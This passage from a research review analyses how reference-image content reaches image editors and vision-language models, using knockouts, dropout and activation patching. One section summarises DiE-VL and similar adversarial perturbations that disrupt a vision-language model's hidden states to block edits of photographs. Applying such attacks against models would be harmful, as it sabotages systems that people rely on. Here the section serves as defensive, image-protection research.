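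But some of the lost content was not fine-grained. In Xu and colleagues' example, the ordinary model drew the wrong clothes and left out a pair of glasses. With dropout, the clothes were right. They also removed the VAE features from OmniGen2, another editor with two encodings, and the output had the wrong shapes and colours as well as the wrong details. Words can describe glasses and colours, so one might have expected the vision-language model to supply them.

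These examples need not conflict with the FLUX.2 result, where colour usually survived when the output could not attend to the reference. Removing the VAE tokens blocks both their direct route to the output and their indirect route through the text tokens. In the ordinary model, colour may have taken the indirect route, as in FLUX.2. The experiment shows that the vision-language model did not fully replace the VAE, but not which route the VAE's content normally takes.

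The vision-language model was frozen, so the improvement with dropout shows that its hidden states already contained enough information to reproduce the clothes, and that the ordinary diffusion model had not learned to use it. How much of the encoder's information an editor uses therefore depends on training.

*3SGen* (2025) and *BLIP3o-NEXT* (2025) found that semantic features alone are not enough in other generators. *3SGen* reports that removing the VAE encoder loses fine detail and also disrupts the spatial layout when the output should follow the reference's structure. The disrupted layout is another sign that the VAE carries more than faces and textures. *BLIP3o-NEXT* got the most consistent edits by supplying VAE features both through cross-attention and by placing them next to the noisy image.

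### What retrained editors learn to use

Xu and colleagues also removed the vision-language model's image features, in both training and inference, and the overall score fell only from 7.415 to 7.408. So an editor can learn to do this task about as well without those features, at least when the VAE is always available during training. This doesn't show that the original Qwen-Image-Edit ignores them. If the vision-language model still processed the images when it encoded the instruction, the words' hidden states may also have carried some image content.

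Xu and colleagues' change to attention gives a hint about the reference→text flow. In the unmodified version, attention from the phrase "Hassan (Fig. 2)" spread over all the references and covered only a small part of the right person. They restricted each such phrase to VAE tokens from the matching region and blocked its attention to the vision-language model's image tokens. After retraining, subject consistency rose from 7.65 to 7.85. This suggests that text tokens can usefully take up VAE content inside the diffusion model, even when they have already received the image from the vision-language model. The gain is small, though, and a retrained model may use this flow more than the original does.

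Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CrossPair*, sent an example through one encoder or both. Their version of Qwen-Image-Edit receives a pair of pictures that demonstrate a change, such as a photograph before and after someone turned it into a drawing, and applies the same change to a third picture. The third picture always went through both encoders. They trained a separate version for each way of encoding the pair:

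| Encoder that receives the example pair | Similarity to the correct result | Agreement with the direction of the change | Similarity to the third picture before editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE only | 0.711 | 0.279 | 0.685 |
| Vision-language model only | 0.768 | 0.343 | 0.618 |
| Both | 0.776 | 0.350 | 0.620 |

The vision-language model alone did almost as well as both encoders together. Many of these changes have a short name, so this result is the best support here for the idea that describable content can enter through the vision-language model. Some prompts also named the change, which probably helped the VAE-only version and reduced the difference.

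Zhao, Jiang and colleagues take the VAE-only version's higher similarity to the unedited picture as evidence that the VAE preserves visual detail. I would be cautious about this, because every version received the unedited picture through the VAE. A version that is worse at using the example may score higher on similarity because it changes the picture less.

### Where the vision-language model loses detail

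WeMMU is a generator that connects Qwen2.5-VL to a diffusion model. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that the diffusion model could reconstruct a picture accurately from the raw features of Qwen2.5-VL's vision encoder. When those features first passed through the language model, the reconstruction kept only the general content. The detail was therefore lost between the language model's input and the generator, which may help explain why vision-language features lack it.

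A shortage of tokens probably didn't cause the loss of detail, because the language model passed its output to the generator through as many tokens as there were image patches. To restore the detail, Yang, Yin and colleagues added a VAE branch, but they connected it to the language model rather than the diffusion model. All image content in WeMMU therefore reaches the generator by a single route, through the language model, so adding the VAE branch cannot show what each of the two routes in Qwen-Image-Edit carries.

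Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *MiVE*, found a similar loss of spatial information in a video editor that uses Qwen3-VL. In the first layer, 36.6% of the attention from the phrase "the person in the video" to the video fell on the person, compared with 22.8% in the last layer. They then trained versions of the editor that used hidden states from the first layer, the last layer or both, and an automated judge scored each version from 0 to 10 on 30 difficult videos.

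The version with both layers scored 9.23 for following the instruction and 8.27 for smooth motion, compared with 8.03 and 6.85 for the version with only the first layer. The version with only the last layer preserved content slightly better than both, scoring 8.28 against 8.05. Early layers seem to add spatial information, but they can't replace later ones. Qwen-Image-Edit uses only the last layer, which may be why it depends so much on the VAE for spatial detail. But all versions of MiVE kept their VAE inputs, so the experiment compares layers of one encoder, not the two encoders.

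### Attacking the vision-language model

DiE-VL, the method that Zhao, Zheng and colleagues introduced, protects photographs by making small changes to their pixels. The changes push the hidden states of Qwen2.5-VL away from those of the original photograph, at the positions of both the image and the instruction. The method needs no access to the diffusion model. They tested the same protected images on Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit, with 200 editing tasks on 100 images, and compared DiE-VL with four earlier methods:

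| Protection and its main target | Step1X-Edit: adherence | Step1X-Edit: identity | Qwen-Image-Edit: adherence | Qwen-Image-Edit: identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.85 | 0.60 | 9.29 | 0.62 |
| AdvDM (VAE) | 8.15 | 0.58 | 9.16 | 0.58 |
| EditShield (VAE) | 8.78 | 0.58 | 9.29 | 0.61 |
| DeContext (attention to the reference) | 6.94 | 0.33 | 8.49 | 0.51 |
| NullEdit (vision-language model) | 5.70 | 0.56 | 8.42 | 0.57 |
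| DiE-VL (vision-language model) | 1.10 | 0.37 | 2.39 | 0.47 |

Adherence, scored from 0 to 10, measures whether the edit makes the requested change and preserves what it should. Identity measures facial similarity on 120 of the tasks. Compared with NullEdit, the strongest baseline, DiE-VL lowered adherence by 80.7% on Step1X-Edit and 71.6% on Qwen-Image-Edit.

This is strong evidence that both editors depend on the vision-language model. It doesn't show which properties of the reference they take from it, partly because a garbled instruction can reduce adherence even if the editor still receives the right colours. Disturbing the hidden states at the instruction's positions alone protected images better than disturbing those at the image's positions alone, which suggests that much of the damage was to the instruction.

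The protected image also enters the VAE. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues write the edit as

y = G(ξ; Φ(F(x; s, u)), E(x))

where F is the vision-language model, s the system prompt, u the instruction, Φ the editor's conversion of the hidden states, E the VAE encoder, ξ the noise and G the diffusion process. The image x appears twice, so replacing it with a protected version changes both inputs. A fairer test would give the protected image to F and the original to E, then reverse them. That is again the test with two different images.

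The weak results of AdvDM and EditShield make it less likely that damage to the VAE explains DiE-VL's success. But those methods barely lowered identity either, so they may not have disrupted the VAE's features enough to matter. Their results therefore can't show that the editors could do without the VAE. Both methods also targeted Step1X-Edit's VAE, so their failure on Qwen-Image-Edit is less informative.

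The identity scores need similar caution. On Step1X-Edit, the detector found no face in 89.2% of the edits protected by DiE-VL, so the average of 0.37 comes from only about 13 faces. DeContext lowered identity slightly more on that editor and affected adherence far less. This fits the idea that facial detail comes mainly from the reference tokens and the interpretation of the instruction from the vision-language model, but these attacks overlap too much to establish it.

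### Whether the design supports the FLUX.2 result

Ge and colleagues argue that the split in FLUX.2 mirrors the design of Qwen-Image-Edit. The parallel is plausible for fine-grained properties, because vision-language features lose detail, removing the VAE harms subject consistency, and strengthening reference→output attention improved facial identity in both models.

The parallel is much weaker for global properties, because in Qwen-Image-Edit both the vision-language model and the VAE encode colour and style. The wrong clothes and missing glasses suggest that trained editors of this kind take some properties that can be described in words from the VAE, even when the vision-language model also encodes them.

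The split would also need a different cause in FLUX.2. In Qwen-Image-Edit, the reference content in the text tokens passes through a language model, which tends to discard detail, before it reaches the diffusion model. In FLUX.2, the text tokens get reference content inside the diffusion transformer, directly from tokens that still contain the detail, so something else must keep a stranger's face out of them. Perhaps the transformer learned to use text tokens for content that prompts can express.

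Qwen-Image-Edit therefore makes the FLUX.2 split less surprising, but adds little evidence that it exists. That evidence still comes from the interventions on FLUX.2 itself. The VAE dropout result also suggests that the split isn't inevitable, because a change in training made an editor take much more of a person's appearance from the vision-language model.

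## The same experiments in models that answer questions about images

Qwen-Image-Edit uses a vision-language model to prepare tokens for an image generator. On its own, such a model takes an image and a question and answers in text. Researchers studied how image content reaches those answers before anyone studied this in image editors, and Ge and colleagues name one such study as the closest precedent for their own.

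### How answering differs from editing

The sequence usually starts with the image tokens, followed by the question and then the answer. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so image content can flow into the question and the answer, but the image tokens stay the same whatever the question is. In FLUX.2, by contrast, the instruction can affect the reference tokens.

The model produces one token per pass. It predicts the first token of the answer at the last token of the prompt, then adds each new token to the sequence before predicting the next. The activations of the image and the question stay fixed after the first pass, whereas an image-editing model normally recomputes its text and reference tokens at every denoising step.

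Knockouts are easier to interpret in these models because attention runs only one way. In FLUX.2, reference content can reach the text tokens through the image being generated. In a model that answers questions, the question tokens can't attend to the answer, so content can't reach them by that route. Content can still bypass a knockout through prompt tokens that the experimenter didn't block, such as the chat template's formatting tokens.

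Success is also easier to measure because the experimenter can read off the probability of the word "blue" and doesn't need a judge to decide whether a picture is bluish.

### Question tokens as a summary of the picture

Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, gave 80 photographs to InternVL2-76B with the request "describe the image". After the first few layers, most of the attention from the answer tokens went to the question tokens, although these made up less than 5% of the sequence and the request has hardly any content. They repeated their experiments on the much smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B and found the same overall pattern.

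To find out what the question tokens held, Kaduri and colleagues blocked attention to the image and had GPT-4 compare the objects in the new description with those in the original one. Precision P is the share of objects in the new description that were also in the original, and recall R is the share of the original objects that survived. The score combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

One photograph shows a US Marine looking at a phone. When the answer tokens could not attend to the image, the description kept three of the eight original objects and added two wrong ones, for a precision of 3/5, a recall of 3/8 and an F1 of 0.46. It still mentioned a person in sunglasses and some greenery, but it omitted the phone and the water bottle and described the white cap as black.

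The average F1 under this knockout was 0.4. The practical maximum was about 0.8 because GPT-4 did not always match objects consistently. The question tokens alone therefore supported roughly half of the maximum score.

Blocking image→question instead reduced F1 to zero. The model repeated "I'm sorry" or said it could not describe images. Kaduri and colleagues take this as evidence that the question tokens hold an essential compressed version of the picture. I think these tokens are less important than the zero suggests. The model predicts the first word of its answer at the last prompt token, which very probably belonged to the blocked group. Without access to the picture, the model can reasonably start with an apology, and the later words then have to continue it even though they can attend to the image. One could test this by fixing the first words as "The image shows" and checking whether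 a correct description follows.

Attention to the image mattered most in the middle layers. Blocking it after layer 40 hardly changed the descriptions, and allowing it only in layers 20 to 40, about a quarter of the network, gave an F1 of 0.75 to 0.81.

For fine-grained content, Kaduri and colleagues examined 231 objects that disappeared from the descriptions when the answer could not attend to the image. They measured where attention from the words for each object went in the unmodified model. In the middle layers, this attention peaked on the object or within one token of it in almost 73% of cases. Attention data shows only where the detail could have come from, but the objects' disappearance under the knockout makes a direct route from the image a convincing explanation.

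#### What the question tokens kept

Kaduri and colleagues also tried to answer new questions from a compressed context, consisting of the tokens of "describe the image" and the few image tokens that received the most attention. The table shows accuracy on yes/no questions, where guessing gives 50%:

| Task | Whole image | Question tokens only | 2% of image tokens only | Question tokens and 5% of image tokens |
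|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 86.7% | 46.7% | 50.0% | 80.0% |
| Counting | 81.7% | 46.7% | 56.7% | 85.0% |
| Kind of scene | 83.5% | 73.5% | 80.5% | 83.0% |
| Celebrities | 83.2% | 70.0% | 52.1% | 79.4% |
| Average of ten tasks | 84.8% | 61.0% | 62.4% | 81.5% |

The question tokens kept information about the kind of scene fairly well, as the text tokens in FLUX.2 seem to, but their results on colour were no better than guessing. On celebrities, they worked much better than the selected image tokens, perhaps because they stored something close to the person's name.

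### Patching with competing answers

Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, used activation patching to find out which route a model normally uses. They ran Qwen3-VL-4B on pairs of pictures with the same question and different answers, then copied the question tokens from one run into the other in every layer. The question tokens now favoured one answer and the image tokens the other. The table shows how often the model gave the answer that matched the question tokens:

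| Task | Drawn shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Name an object | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Say where one object is relative to another | 98.0% | 91.4% |
| Say where an object is in the picture | 0.0% | 89.9% |

So the same model uses the direct route for some tasks and the text route for others. Listing the possible answers in the prompt also shifted object naming towards the text route, but rewording the question did not. Salazar and colleagues replicated their main findings in other models, including InternVL3.5 and LLaVA-1.5.

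They then replaced the picture with random noise and again copied in the question tokens from a run with the real picture. The model ranked the right answer first among the valid ones in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the task. The question tokens had therefore already contained the object's name, but the model did not use it when the image tokens supported a different answer.

Knockouts alone would have given the wrong impression of which route each task normally uses. Blocking the last token's attention to the image changed accuracy by less than four percentage points in every task, including naming, which normally uses the direct route. Blocking the image→question route lowered accuracy by 34.9 points for relations between objects in photographs, but by only 2.7 points for naming. Salazar and colleagues conclude that knockouts can show what a model could do without a route, which may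 differ from what it does when the route is open.

### Template tokens and the spread across heads

Salazar and colleagues left the chat template's tokens out of both the patching and the knockouts. This omission may matter a good deal, judging by the results of Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*. They asked ten models to name the main object in a photograph and blocked the image content reaching one text token at a time. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the image content entered the role label "ASSISTANT" and the colon after it, where the model predicts its answer, and almost none entered the words of the question. In a version of the model reduced to its most important heads, letting image content flow only to these tokens preserved 97.7% of the score for the right answer.

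Some of what Salazar and colleagues call the direct route may therefore pass through template tokens. But in their naming task, patching the image tokens in late layers still changed the answer, so any such relay would have to happen late in the network.

The flow also involved many attention heads. Removing a single head's access to the image usually had little effect, because others compensated. Kim and colleagues instead disabled many random combinations of heads and fitted a linear model:

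predicted score = b + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + …

Here xᵢ is 1 if head i is intact and 0 if it is disabled, and θᵢ estimates the head's contribution. Suppose there are two heads and either is enough for the right answer. The score is then 0 if both are disabled and 1 otherwise. Disabling one head at a time suggests neither matters. Fitting all four combinations gives θ = 0.5 for each head, which correctly splits the credit between them.

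On the real models, the fitted scores had a correlation above 0.88 with the true scores. A head's attention to the image did not predict its contribution. The same method would suit FLUX.2. Ge and colleagues suspect that the model has backup routes, but they blocked only a few fixed groups of tokens.

### Models that also produce images

*The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) compared models that generate only text with models that also generate images. In Chameleon and Emu3, which learned both abilities from scratch, image content reached the text mainly through one token, the end-of-image marker. Blocking the text's attention to that marker harmed captions more than blocking its attention to all the image tokens. In LLaVA and Pixtral, which generate only text, image content came from many image tokens.

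Janus and VILA-U can also generate images but behaved like LLaVA, so the ability to generate images doesn't explain the difference. Unlike Chameleon and Emu3, Janus and VILA-U started from a pretrained language model. The tests covered only captions and questions, so it's unknown whether Chameleon would use the same marker when generating an image.

Another token in Chameleon, the last image token, received even more attention. It accounted for 66% to 86% of the text's attention to the image in the middle and final layers, but its activations contained almost no information about what the picture showed.

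### Colour in the image tokens

The clearest contrast with FLUX.2 concerns colour. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) showed models pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue banana, and asked for the colour. They then copied activations at a single layer from a run with a yellow banana into the run with the blue one, and counted how often the answer changed from "blue" to "yellow". They did this in nine models with 100 pictures each.

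| Copied tokens | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| All tokens | 60–84% |
| Image tokens only | 51–84% |
| Text tokens only | 0–2% |
| Last token only | 0–1% |

In seven of the models, copying only the image tokens had practically the same effect as copying all tokens. In InternVL2 it had 81% of that effect, and in Qwen2-VL 70%. The Qwen2-VL results suggest that the text tokens also carry causal information about the colour, although Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that they carry none. Copying all tokens changed 82 answers, while copying only the image tokens changed 57. In at least 25 cases, then, the text tokens must have held enough information about the original colour to prevent the change. Copying only the text tokens could not change the answer because the image tokens still contained a competing colour.

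### Why these results can all be right

The answers differ partly because of the layer. In *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) took questions that seven models answered correctly for a clear photograph and wrongly for a blurred, noisy or dark version. They ran each model on the degraded version and, one layer at a time, replaced the activations of either the image tokens or all the tokens after the image with those from the clear photograph.

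Restoring the image tokens repaired answers only up to a certain layer, after which the text tokens already contained the image information needed for the answer. Restoring the text tokens worked only from a certain layer onward. These ranges overlapped, so there was a band of layers where restoring either group was enough. Patching only before this band would therefore suggest that only the image tokens matter, while patching only after it would suggest the same of the text tokens. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched at one layer per model, which was probably early enough for the image tokens to dominate.

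The depth of the limit also varies between models. Predicting it from the average relative depth in the other models gave an error of 3.65 layers. Using a separate test, which replaced the image tokens with those of a grey picture, reduced the error to 1.53 layers. The location of FLUX.2's binding layers is therefore a poor predictor of where they would be in another editor.

Patching also isolates different things depending on how the two runs differ. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) used the same collection of recoloured objects as Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, but kept the picture fixed and changed the question. One version asked for the colour of the strawberry in the picture and the other asked what colour a strawberry usually is. Patching the last token had done almost nothing in the banana experiment, but here it often changed the answer when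 done in the second half of the network.

Disabling only 2.5% to 4.8% of the heads switched 68% to 96% of the answers from the usual colour to the visible one, but changed at most 7.5% of the answers about the visible colour. These heads control whether the model answers from the picture or from memory. The two studies don't conflict, because the picture's colour can be stored across hundreds of image tokens while the model selects at the last token whether to use it.

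Information can also remain in a token after it has stopped affecting the output. In five of the models Bhutani and colleagues studied, a simple classifier could still read the answer from the activations in layers where restoring the image tokens no longer repaired the output.

#### Corrupting the picture with noise

Some experiments remove the picture's content instead of exchanging it. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, wanted to know why models report objects that aren't in the picture. They added random noise to every visual token before the first layer, at three times the tokens' normal standard deviation, which reduced accuracy to chance. They then restored one attention or MLP component at a time and measured

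indirect effect = Δ(component restored) − Δ(noise only)

where Δ is the score of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. Restoring a whole group of components had, on average, only 32% of the effect that their separate effects would add up to. Much of what they carry is therefore redundant. Scaling down the components linked to errors reduced hallucinations by up to 76%.

The noise method finds components that matter for the answer, but it's less useful for tracing one property. Noise removes the object, its colour and its position together, so a restored component could be supplying any of them. Noise may also change the path that information takes through the model. In Salazar and colleagues' noise experiment, the question tokens determined the answer even for tasks where the model normally doesn't use them. Swapping a yellow reference for a green one, as in the FLUX.2 experiments,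 avoids both problems.

### Where the comparison with editors holds

In both image-editing models and models that answer questions about images, text tokens pick up image content that the words don't mention, and later tokens can use it. Much of this content also ends up in tokens with little meaning of their own, such as the padding in FLUX.2, the role label in LLaVA and the end-of-image marker in Chameleon.

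The causes may differ, though. In LLaVA, the role label comes at the end of the prompt, where it can attend to both the picture and the complete question, which could explain why the relevant content collects there. In FLUX.2, every text token can attend to the whole sequence, so position doesn't explain why the padding holds more image information than the instruction does.

The division between global and fine-grained content only partly matches the one in FLUX.2, which separates content that words can convey from content they can't. The details that Kaduri and colleagues traced to local image tokens were objects such as a plastic spoon or a tube of toothpaste. These are easy to describe in a sentence, so they're fine-grained only in the sense of being small or unimportant to the scene. Ge and colleagues did not measure what happens to a small, easily named object in the reference image,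 so we don't know which side of FLUX.2's division it would fall on.

Colour seems to travel mainly through the text in FLUX.2, whereas it stayed mainly in the image tokens in the banana experiment. Salazar and colleagues also describe a study by Cui and colleagues in which the last token read a square's colour directly from the image. The tasks may explain why FLUX.2 differs. The banana question concerns one object among others, and the image tokens at its position already hold its colour. The FLUX.2 references were plain squares, whose colour belongs to the whole image. An edit that borrows the colour of one object in a crowded photograph would be a fairer comparison.

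### Where it fails

An answer in words only needs information that words can express, so the text route can replace the direct one, as it did in every task that Salazar and colleagues tested. An editor needs far more information to reproduce a stranger's face, so the flexible rerouting in vision-language models doesn't suggest that an editor's text tokens can supply a face.

One-way attention also makes patching simpler in these models than in editors. Everything before the image is identical in both runs, so only the image tokens and the text tokens after them can differ. Bhutani and colleagues point out that copying degraded image tokens into a clean run therefore creates exactly the same state as copying clean text tokens into a degraded run. A single experiment tests both whether the image tokens are necessary and whether the text tokens are sufficient. In an editor, these are separate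 experiments because the output tokens form another group that may already hold reference content.

The noise experiment suggests a check for FLUX.2. Copying text tokens between portrait edits almost never transferred identity, but a competing photograph was always present. Salazar and colleagues got an equally clear null result for naming objects, and it disappeared when they replaced the competing picture with noise. The text-to-image lens also removed the competing photograph, but only by moving the text tokens to a different block. A closer match to the noise experiment would be to give FLUX.2 a reference of pure noise and copy the text tokens from a portrait edit into the same positions in all 32 blocks. If the face still did not appear, there would be considerably stronger evidence that the text tokens don't hold it.
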